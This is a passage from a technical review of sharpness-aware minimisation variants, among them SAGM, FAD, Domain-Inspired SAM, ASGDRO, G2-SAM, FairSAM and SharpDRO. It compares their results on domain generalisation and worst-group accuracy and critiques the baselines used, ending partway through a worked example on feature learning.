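Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching (SAGM), by Wang and colleagues, addresses a weakness in SAM's objective. The objective is the sum of loss and sharpness, so a sharp minimum can score better than a flatter one if its loss is low enough. At ρ = 0.05, a minimum with loss 0.01 and curvature 80 has a highest nearby loss of 0.11. A minimum with loss 0.10 and curvature 16 has a highest nearby loss of 0.12, so SAM's objective is lower at the first, even though it is five times sharper.

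SAGM tries to lower the loss, the highest nearby loss and the gap between them together. Write L_p(w) for the loss after SAM's uphill move from w, and g for the gradient at w. The objective is

minimise L(w) + L_p(w − αg)

where α is a small constant, 0.001 or 0.0005. For such a small α this is approximately

L(w) + L_p(w) − α (g_p · g)

where g_p is the gradient of L_p. The last term is lowest when the two gradients are long and point the same way. If they agree in direction, a step that lowers the loss also lowers the highest nearby loss, and the two goals no longer conflict.

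SAGM averaged 66.1% on the five datasets, against 64.5% for SAM and 65.1% for Surrogate Gap SAM. To test the matching term, Wang and colleagues also trained networks on L + L_p alone and got 64.8%.

The 1.3-point gain from the matching term is surprising. SAM takes its second gradient at a distance ρ uphill from w, while SAGM takes it at ρ − α‖g‖. With ρ = 0.05, α = 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, SAGM's distance is 0.049 instead of 0.05. SAGM needs no more compute than SAM, which implies that, like SAM, it treats the shifted point as fixed when it takes this gradient. If so, the matching term only shortens this distance, and the change is small unless gradients are much longer than 1. Some of the gain may come from tuning α, which the version without matching doesn't have.

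### Flatness-Aware Minimisation

Flatness-Aware Minimisation (FAD), by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, penalises two kinds of sharpness. The first, R₀, is SAM's worst-case rise in loss within a distance ρ. The second, R₁, is ρ times the length of the longest gradient within the same distance. The objective is

minimise L(w) + β [ aR₀ + (1 − a)R₁ ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty and a sets the balance between its parts. At the bottom of a bowl with top curvature λmax, R₀ is ½ρ²λmax and R₁ is ρ²λmax, so the two measures carry the same information. They differ when the surface isn't a simple bowl. *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* (2023), which introduced the second measure, gives the example of a neighbourhood with several small minima. The highest loss can be the same however many dips there are, but more dips mean steeper slopes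 between them, and R₁ detects these.

FAD approximates the gradient of the whole penalty with four ordinary gradients per step, twice as many as SAM. In the timed comparison, it took about 50% longer than SAM for the same number of steps, but 5,000 steps of FAD reached 78.7%, while 15,000 steps of SAM reached 78.0%. When FAD was used on only 10% or 50% of the steps, with ordinary gradient descent on the rest, it still beat SAM on PACS and NICO++ and trained faster.

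FAD averaged 67.6% accuracy over all six datasets, 1.2 points more than SAM. Its largest gain over SAM was on PACS, where it scored 88.2% against 85.3%, and the two tied on TerraIncognita. On PACS, FAD also had the lowest λmax (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) and the lowest sum of Hessian eigenvalues of the six optimisers compared.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also reran SWAD with Adam and got an average of 65.3%, lower than the 66.9% that Cha and colleagues reported. Their Adam baseline was 63.3%, so SWAD's gain shrank to 2.0 points. Replacing Adam with FAD in SWAD raised the average to 66.5%. Unlike SAM, FAD improved SWAD, which counts against the idea that a flatness-seeking optimiser always interferes with SWAD's weight averaging.

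### Domain-Inspired SAM

Domain-Inspired SAM, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, changes only the direction of the uphill move. Training domains differ in difficulty, and a domain the network hasn't learned well yet tends to have the largest gradient. That domain then dominates SAM's uphill move, and the perturbation says little about sharpness in the domains already learned. The method therefore chooses the move ε to maximise

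the average loss at w + ε − c × the variance of the domains' losses at w + ε

where c is 0.1 by default. In the gradient that sets the uphill direction, domain i then has the weight

(its share of the data) − (2c/M) × (its loss − the mean loss over domains)

with M the number of training domains. Take three domains of equal size with losses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. In plain SAM each has a weight of 0.333. Here the weights become 0.353, 0.347 and 0.300, so the hardest domain has less influence on the uphill move. The downhill step still uses the average loss over all the data. The extra work is about 0.01 seconds per step.

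The change can be added to other versions of SAM. It raised SAM from 64.5% to 66.4%, Surrogate Gap SAM from 65.1% to 66.8% and SAGM from 66.1% to 67.0%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues report a 1.9-point improvement for SAGM, but their scores differ by 0.9 points. Adding CORAL's feature alignment to SAGM with the change brought it to 67.9%.

The method also worked at larger radii than SAM, with ρ up to 0.2 on PACS (0.09 for SAM) and 0.13 on OfficeHome (0.06 for SAM).

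### Comparing the three methods

The table shows averages over the five DomainBed datasets. The FAD row leaves out NICO++ to match the others.

| Method | Gradients per step | ERM | SAM | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGM | 2 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 66.1 |
| FAD | 4 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Domain-Inspired SAM | 2 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 66.4 |

TerraIncognita inflates the gains in the first and last rows. On that dataset, SAGM beat SAM by 5.5 points and Domain-Inspired SAM beat it by 4.6, but most of each gain only made up for SAM scoring below ERM. On the other four datasets, the average gain over SAM was about 0.7 points for SAGM and 1.2 for Domain-Inspired SAM.

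Domain-Inspired SAM scored 94.8% on held-out images from TerraIncognita's training domains, compared with 88.9% for SAM. Its advantage over SAM on that dataset therefore comes at least partly from fitting the training domains better, which is a different benefit from flatness.

Wang and colleagues discuss SWAD and reuse the SAM scores from its paper, but leave SWAD's 66.9% out of their main comparison. SAGM and Domain-Inspired SAM each score slightly below that, and match it only when combined. Another group measured 65.3% for SWAD, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

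### Large pretrained models

By 2024 many researchers had moved from ResNet-50 to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with the class names, which is called zero-shot classification. Zhang, Fan and colleagues applied SAM and Domain-Inspired SAM to CLIPOOD, a method for fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder for new domains. They used a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder (a vision transformer) and tested it on the same five datasets. The table gives accuracy (%) on unseen domains.

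| Dataset | Zero-shot | ERM | CLIPOOD | CLIPOOD + SAM | CLIPOOD + Domain-Inspired SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| VLCS | 81.7 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| OfficeHome | 82.0 | 83.3 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 33.4 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| DomainNet | 57.5 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Average | 70.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 78.8 |

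Changing the model made far more difference than changing the optimiser. CLIP's zero-shot average of 70.2% is higher than the best ResNet-50 result above, and fine-tuning it with plain ERM raises the average to 76.7%. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which very probably included drawings and paintings, so the hidden domains are less new to it than to a network trained on ImageNet photos. The exception is camera-trap images, where zero-shot CLIP does poorly and fine-tuning almost doubles its accuracy.

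Plain SAM lowered CLIPOOD's average by one point. Scores fell on DomainNet (by 4.5 points) and OfficeHome (by 1.7), but not on TerraIncognita, where SAM does poorly with ResNet-50. SAM's results with ResNet-50 therefore don't predict which datasets it will help or hurt with CLIP.

SAM did help when far less of the model was trained. CoOp, another way to adapt CLIP, trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before each class name. Adding SAM raised the average from 73.4% to 74.2%, and Domain-Inspired SAM raised it to 74.8%.

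Domain-Inspired SAM's 0.9-point gain on CLIPOOD also depends on the baseline. The table's 77.9% comes from rerunning CLIPOOD's published code, but its developers had reported 78.6%. Against that figure, the gain is only 0.2 points.

The benefit was clearer in a harder test, in which Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed half of the classes in OfficeHome and DomainNet from training, then tested on the unseen domain with all the classes. On the classes left out of training, zero-shot CLIP averaged 67.4% accuracy and CLIPOOD 66.9%, so fine-tuning had slightly reduced CLIP's accuracy. Adding SAM to CLIPOOD left the average at 66.9%, while adding Domain-Inspired SAM raised it to 69.7%. On the classes seen in training, both methods raised the average from 76.0% to 77.0%.

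Newer work with CLIP has focused on how to use the model's features. *SHED* (2026) fine-tunes the same ViT-B/16 image encoder with AdamW and tries to even out differences in style between domains. Evening out style without any training improved on zero-shot CLIP by about 0.84 points on average. SHED is compared mainly with CLIPood, VLV2-SD and CLIPCEIL, none of which is a SAM variant. It beat CLIPCEIL, the strongest of them, by 0.5 points on TerraIncognita and 0.3 on DomainNet. Differences between the leading methods are now about as small as SAM's lead over ERM was in 2021. Because the comparison leaves out SAM, it can't show whether seeking flat minima would improve these methods further.

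Cross-domain few-shot learning, a related task, offers some support for flatness in large models. A network trains on plentiful images from one source, then classifies images from a very different one, such as medical scans, with only one or five labelled examples per class. In *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Yi, Zou and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and added extra input vectors while training it on the first source. Accuracy on the new sources fell when training could adjust these vectors and rose when they were random noise.

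Yi and colleagues measured sharpness by adding noise to the network's attention maps, which set how much each part of an image influences the others. The networks with adjustable vectors were the sharpest and those with random vectors the flattest, and the flatter networks transferred better. Yi and colleagues interpret the random vectors as a form of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), but their noise perturbs attention, whereas SAM reduces sharpness with respect to the weights. The random vectors may also help as data augmentation does, by stopping the network from relying on the background, with flatness as a side effect.

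## Does SAM help the subgroups a model serves worst?

SAM alone has no reliable effect on worst-group accuracy. It has raised that accuracy by several points on some datasets and lowered it on others, and the size of the gain often depends on which paper's ERM score researchers use as the baseline. Giving rare groups more weight in training helps far more, often raising worst-group accuracy by 20 points or more. Adding SAM to group weighting usually gains a few more points, but several of these results come from comparing new runs with scores copied from earlier papers.

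### How a flat average can hide a steep group

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the training examples and another makes up 5%. Two networks, A and B, both minimise the loss for both groups, but the curvature around the minimum differs. The table covers a single direction, with ρ = 0.1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for the large group | 1 | 10 |
| Curvature for the small group | 100 | 10 |
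| Curvature of the average loss | 5.95 | 10 |
| Rise in the average loss | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Rise in the small group's loss | 0.50 | 0.05 |

SAM penalises the rise in the average loss, so it favours network A, where the small group's loss rises ten times as much as in B. The problem gets worse as the group shrinks. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. At that share, A would have the lower average curvature until the small group's curvature reached about 770. SAM also computes its uphill move from one batch at a time, and nearly half of all random batches of 64 would contain no waterbirds on land.

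Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *FairSAM* that SAM favours the majority because each group influences it in proportion to its size. *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima* (2025) more cautiously warns that SAM may widen the gap between groups.

This argument holds if gradients are about equally long in every group. But the gradients of common examples shrink once the network has fitted them. If the average gradient then has length 0.01 in the large group and 1 in the small one, the large group contributes 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and the small group 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The uphill move mostly raises the small group's loss, so SAM would protect that group. The balance can shift during training, and only measurements can show which effect is stronger.

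Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, estimated sharpness (λmax) separately for the majority and minority groups of Waterbirds. After ERM, it was 990 for the majority and 4,894 for the minority. After Adaptive SAM, it was 972 and 5,475, so the network was 2% flatter for the majority and 12% sharper for the minority. Despite the extra sharpness for the minority, Adaptive SAM had a higher worst-group accuracy than the ERM score they compared it with.

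### Plain SAM, with and without group labels

Worst-group scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the settings. If the validation data has group labels, they can keep the network with the highest worst-group score on that data. Without group labels, they have to use average accuracy or a fixed recipe.

Kim and colleagues used group labels. They trained networks with Adaptive SAM, tried ρ = 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and averaged three runs. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy (%).

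| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Adaptive SAM, average | Adaptive SAM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 97.4 | 72.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 93.6 | 43.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 92.6 | 61.6 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 82.2 | 68.6 |

In CelebA, the network has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people are men, so blond men are the hardest group. In CivilComments, the network decides whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of a race, religion or gender can mislead it. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue.

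Kim and colleagues found that adaptive SAM gained 8.7 points over ERM on Waterbirds and lost 4.5 on CelebA, but they copied the ERM scores from earlier papers, and these scores vary widely. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 70.7% ± 3.3 for ERM on Waterbirds and 44.9% ± 5.3 on CelebA. With those baselines, adaptive SAM gains only 1.7 points on Waterbirds and loses 1.6 on CelebA, both within the noise. With the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ERM on Waterbirds, it gains 12.4 points. The comparison is not a fair test of SAM, because the result depends more on the choice of baseline than on the method.

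In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues trained every method themselves on a set of digit images they had built. Both the colour and the shape of a digit identify its class. A white box in the corner is a misleading clue, because its position matches the class in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the test images. When they removed the colour from the test images, ERM scored 34.6% and Adaptive SAM 34.8%, both worse than guessing between the two classes. Adaptive SAM did not reduce the network's reliance on the box here.

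Two papers that kept ρ at 0.05 give the closest evidence on settings chosen without group labels. *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima* used a pretrained ResNet-50 and the same training recipe for every dataset. On Waterbirds and CelebA, SAM had higher average accuracy than ERM but only marginally better worst-group accuracy. On a version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the label for 99% of the training images, SAM's worst-group accuracy was 38.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The recipe did not allow for tuning ρ, so a better value might have helped.

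Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and tested it on clean images and images corrupted with snow or noise. The four tasks came from CelebA, the face dataset FairFace and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, and each divided people into two groups by age or gender. On corrupted images, SAM raised the accuracy of the worse-off group in all four tasks, by 0.7, 5.5, 5.2 and 11.7 points. On clean images, the changes were −1.3, +0.5, +3.3 and −0.3 points. The gap between the groups on corrupted images narrowed in three tasks, though by only 0.3 points in one, and widened on FairFace, where both groups gained.

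These results don't support the broad claim that SAM favours the majority, but they also don't test the problem that makes CelebA hard. Grouping people only by gender averages the few blond men with all the other men, so a network could fail on blond men and still score well for both genders.

### What group weighting achieves alone

Sagawa and colleagues' method for protecting small groups is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

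minimise over w: the largest L_g(w) over all groups g

L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the method keeps a weight for each group and at every step raises the weights of groups with high loss. It needs a group label for every training example.

Group DRO's gains are much larger than SAM's. On CelebA, with strong weight decay, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for Group DRO. The group labels don't have to be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the original four groups with 64 groups defined by hair colour and five other attributes, accuracy on the worst of the original four was still 78.9%.

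Sampling every group equally also works well. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested eight methods, not including SAM, on five image datasets. On their new dataset SpuCoSun, which has four classes and 16 groups, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 29.3% to 69.9%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 79.1%. They also found that a poor choice of hyperparameters can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, even within a carefully chosen range. They therefore tried the same 16 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and reran the best three with three random seeds.

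All the group-aware versions of SAM below use group labels in training, as Group DRO does. Comparing them with plain SAM or ERM mixes the effect of flatness with the effect of the labels, so they should be compared with group weighting alone. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) helps readers avoid this confusion by listing whether each method uses group labels in training, validation or both.

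### Flat for every group: ASGDRO

Adaptive Sharpness-aware Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (ASGDRO) puts Group DRO and Adaptive SAM together. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, the published version of the 2022 work, give the objective as

minimise over w: the largest value of L_g(w + ε), over every group g and every ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

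For small ρ, this is approximately the largest value of L_g + ρ‖∇L_g‖ over the groups, where ∇L_g is the gradient of group g's loss. A minimum therefore has to be both low and flat for every group. One training step works as follows:

1. Compute a single uphill move ε from the average loss, with Adaptive SAM's rescaling.
2. Measure each group's loss at w + ε.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(0.01 × that loss), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
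4. Average the groups' gradients at w + ε using these weights, and apply the result to w.

If one group's loss stays at 0.1 and another's at 2.0, the second group's weight grows by about 1.9% relative to the first at each step, and by a factor of 6.7 after 100 steps.

Step 1 uses one shared uphill move, whereas the objective gives each group its own. The 2025 paper does this to save computation. The 2022 version also argues that separate moves would be an unreliable guide to sharpness when group losses differ greatly in size.

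SAM can miss the sharpness of a small group when it uses one perturbation for the whole batch. Suppose the large group makes up 95% of the batch and has gradient (1, 0), while the small group makes up 5% and has gradient (0, 2). The average gradient is (0.95, 0.1), and a perturbation of length ρ along it raises the small group's loss by about 0.21ρ. A perturbation of the same length along the small group's own gradient would raise it by 2ρ, so the shared perturbation captures only about a tenth of the small group's sharpness. If every batch contained the two groups in equal numbers, it would capture about 90%.

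The table compares the worst-group accuracies (%) of Group DRO and ASGDRO.

| Dataset | Group DRO | ASGDRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 91.0 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 90.0 | 2.8 |
| CivilComments | 70.0 | 71.4 | 1.4 |
| MultiNLI | 77.7 | 79.0 | 1.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 68.6 | 74.2 | 5.6 |

This comparison is not fair either. Kim and colleagues copied the Group DRO scores from earlier papers but trained ASGDRO themselves, choosing ρ from the same four values by worst-group validation accuracy. This search gave ASGDRO four times as many settings as Group DRO, and each of its steps computes two gradients instead of one. A gain of one or two points could come from either advantage, and the rise on Waterbirds is too small to count as an improvement.

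Kim and colleagues also compared the two methods under DomainBed's protocol, applying each to DPLCLIP, which adapts CLIP to new domains by learning prompts. Average accuracy over four datasets was 75.6% for Group DRO and 77.5% for ASGDRO, with the largest gain on TerraIncognita. On the digits with the misleading white box, Group DRO scored 57.5% and ASGDRO 66.6%, though ASGDRO's score varied by 5.6 points between runs. These comparisons are fairer, and they favour ASGDRO. But the first concerns unseen domains and the second uses simple artificial images, so there is still little evidence for real subgroups.

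Most of the flattening in these networks comes from the group weighting. On Waterbirds, λmax for the minority was 4,894 after ERM, 447 after Group DRO and 342 after ASGDRO. Group DRO, which takes no uphill step, reduced the curvature of the minority's loss about elevenfold, and ASGDRO reduced the remaining curvature by about a quarter.

### Sharpness only where the loss is highest: G2-SAM

Group-gap Guided SAM (G2-SAM), the method of *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima*, picks the quarter of groups with the highest loss at each step. It then minimises

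their average loss + λ × their average rise in loss

where each group's rise comes from its own uphill move of length ρ = 0.05, and λ = 0.1 sets the strength of the penalty. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each, so the method trains only on the worst one at any moment.

For a single group, the objective is the same as

(1 − λ) × L_g(w) + λ × L_g(w + ε_g)

At λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.9 times the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the SAM loss, so it penalises sharpness a tenth as strongly as SAM does at the same ρ. At λ = 1, it is SAM applied to the worst group. Above 1, the ordinary loss has a negative coefficient, which may explain why worst-group accuracy fell at very large λ. The name is slightly misleading, because the "gap" is between a group's loss before and after the uphill move, and nothing in the formula directly makes the groups equally sharp.

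G2-SAM reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 90.2% on CelebA, where it beat Group DRO by over three points. However, these scores include a second stage that retrains the network's last layer after the main training. In the paper's Waterbirds comparison where every method had a similar stage using group-balanced data, plain SAM did slightly better than G2-SAM on the worst group. Most of G2-SAM's apparent advantage on that dataset therefore comes from the last-layer training, which doesn't need a group-aware optimiser.

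The paper's tests of its own components are more informative because they change one thing at a time. On Colored MNIST, removing the sharpness term and keeping only the weighting of the worst groups lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.2 points. On FairFace, which the paper divides into 14 groups by gender and race, applying the penalty to the worst groups gave 93.6% worst-group accuracy, only about a point more than the 92.5% from applying it to randomly chosen groups. The paper also compared different shares of groups on FairFace before settling on a quarter, so its scores there benefit from some tuning.

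G2-SAM needs less computation than ordinary SAM because it computes the extra gradients only for the selected groups. On Waterbirds, it took 26% longer per epoch than ERM and used 51% more memory.

### Equal influence for each group: FairSAM

FairSAM aims at a different kind of fairness, in which noise in the images should harm every demographic group equally. It gives each example i a weight γ_i and minimises

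the sum over all examples of γ_i × (the highest loss of example i within ρ of w)

The example weights in each group must add up to the same constant, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Within a group, examples with a higher nearby loss get more weight. Computing a separate uphill move for every example would be slow, so Dai and colleagues use one move per batch, along the gradient of a weighted loss. They set ρ = 0.05.

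The table gives the accuracy (%) of the worse-off group on damaged images.

| Task and groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | SAM | FairSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, big nose, by age | 63.1 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 69.8 |
| CelebA, blond hair, by gender | 82.4 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 91.4 |
| FairFace, gender, by age | 56.9 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs, by gender | 63.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 79.8 |

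FairSAM did best in every row, beating Group DRO by 0.9 to 16.9 points. Dai and colleagues trained all the methods themselves, which is fairer than copying scores from other papers. But on FairFace, Group DRO did ten points worse than ordinary training, which suggests a poorly tuned baseline or a bad match with the task. FairSAM's 1.6-point lead over SAM is a better guide on that dataset, but it may be noise. Dai and colleagues leave out standard deviations because they were usually below 0.1 points, yet in their search over ρ on FairFace, accuracy on damaged images varies by about three points between runs.

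They also tried using SAM for the disadvantaged group only, with ordinary training for the other. The worse-off group did about one point better than with standard SAM on each of the first three tasks, but 5.3 points worse on CheXpert. With DINOv3, a much stronger pretrained network, the differences between methods were smaller. On FairFace images with uneven noise, the worse-off group's accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training, 64.8% with Group DRO, 66.1% with SAM and 67.1% with FairSAM.

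Dai and colleagues' main measure compares how much accuracy each group loses when the images are damaged. A method can therefore improve its score by making the better-off group lose more accuracy. In the big-nose task, FairSAM cut the difference between the two groups' accuracy drops by 4.8 points compared with SAM, but 3.1 of those points came from a larger drop for the better-off group. The measure also ignores gaps that exist on clean images. On FairFace, FairSAM had the smallest difference in drops, 0.7 points, but the widest accuracy gap between the groups on damaged images, 11.7 points.

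The best ρ for this measure on FairFace was 0.05, but the scores at 0.01 and 0.02 differed from the best score by no more than the variation between runs. Values of 0.08 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images without making the losses more equal.

### SharpDRO and the failure with small networks

SharpDRO, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies SAM to the worst-case distribution. Its groups are levels of image damage, from none to severe. It aims to find the level with the highest average loss and minimise that level's highest loss within ρ of the weights.

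The published code does something milder, as Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, found when they examined it. Each update adds two gradients:

ordinary gradient at w + weighted average of the levels' gradients at w + ε

SharpDRO gives more weight to levels with a high loss, much as Group DRO does, and its ε follows the gradient of the average loss. It therefore uses a shared uphill move, as ASGDRO does, and fails to account for small groups in the same way.

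Holland and Hamada point out that Huang and colleagues tested SharpDRO only with large networks and with severe damage as the rarest case. Holland and Hamada reproduced this set-up on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30, which has 30 ImageNet classes. About one training image in 270 had the most severe noise. They tried radii from 0.0125 to 0.4 for SharpDRO and measured balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the six severity levels.

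They compared SharpDRO with ERM and with their own method, which puts extra weight on the hardest examples and penalises losses far from a chosen value. Their method needs no group labels and only one gradient per step. With a WideResNet, it beat ERM and did about as well as SharpDRO. The results changed little when severe damage was as common as mild damage, or more common.

The choice of network mattered much more. When they replaced the WideResNet with a small network of two convolutional and two hidden layers, both robust methods scored below ERM on all three datasets, and SharpDRO fell by far the most. They suggest that a small network has similar losses at every level of damage, so the "worst" level at any step is close to random. SharpDRO also had a large gap between training and test loss, which suggests that it concentrated on images too badly damaged for the network to learn from.

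This is a reason to be cautious about applying worst-case methods to any network, but it doesn't show that SAM caused the failure. Holland and Hamada did not train the small network with Group DRO alone or SAM alone, so either part of SharpDRO could be responsible. Their own method also did worse than ERM. It doesn't use SAM's second gradient, though it does use gradient ascent when losses fall below the chosen value. Like SharpDRO, it emphasises hard examples, which may be part of the cause. They also kept the learning rate from the WideResNet experiments, and a rate suited to the small network might have reduced the shortfall. Balanced accuracy also differs from SharpDRO's goal, since a method can protect the worst level while lowering the average over all six.

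## Does SAM learn features that ordinary training neglects?

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that on some image datasets, networks trained with SAM represented hard-to-learn features better than networks given ordinary training (ERM). They attribute this to how SAM's uphill step changes the gradient, rather than to flatness. Their evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from an artificial problem with four inputs, and later theoretical results conflict on whether SAM makes networks use more features or fewer.

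### Simplicity bias and linear probes

A feature here is a property of the input that helps to predict the label. Most images have several. For example, we can recognise a cat by its fur, eyes or tail. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label well and neglect the rest. Once the network uses the easy feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example's loss and gradient are almost zero, so it contributes little to learning harder features. Neglecting those features is harmless while they agree with the easy one, but it does harm under a shift that leaves only the harder feature predictive.

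Test accuracy can't show whether a network has learned a second feature, because the last layer may ignore information that the earlier layers supply. Springer and colleagues therefore used linear probing. They froze the trained network and replaced its last layer with a new linear layer, the probe, which they trained to predict one chosen feature. The probe's training data was balanced, with every combination of features equally common, so the probe could not, for example, use hair colour to guess gender. The feature's probing error is the probe's error on new balanced data.

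Springer and colleagues used four datasets with two labelled features each. CelebA (hair colour and gender) and Waterbirds (bird type and background) are the face and bird datasets described earlier. In CIFAR-MNIST, each input joins a photograph of an aeroplane or a car to a handwritten 0 or 1, and each type of photograph always appears with the same digit. FMNIST-MNIST pairs clothing images with digits in the same way, using five classes. They call the feature with the lower probing error under ERM "easy" and the other "hard". The table gives probing errors (%), with standard deviations over four runs.

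| Dataset | Feature | ERM | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour (easy) | 10.9 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA | gender (hard) | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 15.1 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | bird type (easy) | 11.7 ± 2.3 | 7.8 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | background (hard) | 21.8 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 2.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | digit (easy) | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | photograph (hard) | 12.7 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.5 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | digit (easy) | 5.8 ± 4.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
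| FMNIST-MNIST | clothing (hard) | 11.6 ± 1.9 | 10.5 ± 0.4 |

SAM lowered the hard feature's error on all four datasets. The improvement is clear on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, but the spreads overlap on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST. On those two, SAM improved the easy feature much more than the hard one, so the table is stronger evidence that SAM learns better features than that it favours neglected ones. The SAM networks were also slightly more accurate on data like their training data (4.3% error against 4.7% on CelebA), so part of the gain in both features may reflect better training.

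The labels "easy" and "hard" can also be confusing. In CelebA and Waterbirds, the network has to predict the easy features, while the hard features, gender and background, are misleading clues. Representing the background better does not help classify waterbirds on land. The important result for that task is the drop in probing error for bird type, from 11.7% to 7.8%.

Springer and colleagues tried several learning rates for both SAM and ERM, but for SAM they also tried several values of ρ. On CelebA and Waterbirds the values were 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07, which gave SAM four times as many settings as ERM. They report only the best setting, so their results on real images don't show how feature quality changes with ρ.

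### A line and a spiral

To study the mechanism, Springer and colleagues built a problem in which they could vary ρ and see each feature separately. Each example has four inputs. The first two form the easy feature, which places a point on a straight line, with the two labels on opposite sides of the centre. The other two form the hard feature, which places a point on one of two interlocking spiral arms, one for each label. Winding the spiral more tightly makes this feature harder. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

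The network processes each feature separately, by setting the other one's inputs to zero, and gets two numbers, Φ_easy and Φ_hard. The last layer combines them into a score:

f = v_easy Φ_easy + v_hard Φ_hard

The label y is +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of f. Each feature has its own number, so we can tell how well the network has learned the spiral from the sign of Φ_hard, without a probe.

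They also simplified SAM into LSAM, in which the uphill step changes only the two last-layer weights, v_easy and v_hard, while the downhill step still updates the whole network. They trained on 300 points in batches of five.

Both ERM and LSAM classified the examples perfectly, but ERM learned only the line well, while LSAM learned both the line and the spiral. For spirals wound through 400, 600 and 800 degrees, the spiral's error was highest under ERM (ρ = 0) and fell as ρ grew. The radii went up to about 2, far above the usual 0.05, but the whole perturbation here falls on two weights, so these values don't apply to ordinary networks.

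LSAM still beat ERM when Springer and colleagues added random noise to the features, flipped up to 10% of them to the wrong label, or blanked out up to 40%. The benefit shrank with very large batches, which fits the finding that SAM needs small groups of examples. The best ρ was similar across batch sizes, though batch size affected the result more when ρ was large.

### Two effects in the gradient

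The explanation starts from the gradient for the network's earlier weights, θ. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), a single example contributes

−y × λ × (v_easy ∇Φ_easy + v_hard ∇Φ_hard), where λ = 1 / (1 + e^(yf))

The importance weight λ sets how much the example counts. It is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example and close to 0 for one that the network classifies correctly with confidence. The bracket mixes two directions, one that changes the easy feature and one that changes the hard feature, in proportions set by the last-layer weights.

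LSAM computes this gradient after its uphill move, so it uses perturbed values of v_easy and v_hard. The uphill move lowers each last-layer weight in proportion to the batch average of λyΦ for its feature. If the network has learned a feature well, yΦ is large and positive in almost every example, so that feature's weight falls a lot. If it has learned a feature badly, positive and negative values of yΦ partly cancel and the weight hardly changes. The perturbed ratio v_hard/v_easy is therefore higher than the real one. In the experiments, the perturbed ratio rose with ρ, while the real ratio stayed nearly constant.

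Suppose both last-layer weights are 1 and ρ = 0.5. In example A, the easy feature is right by a wide margin and the hard feature is wrong. In example B, both features are right by a narrow margin. The uphill move changes the weights to (0.51, 0.89).

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| yΦ_easy | 4 | 1 |
| yΦ_hard | −1 | 1 |
| Importance weight, ERM | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| Importance weight, LSAM | 0.238 | 0.198 |

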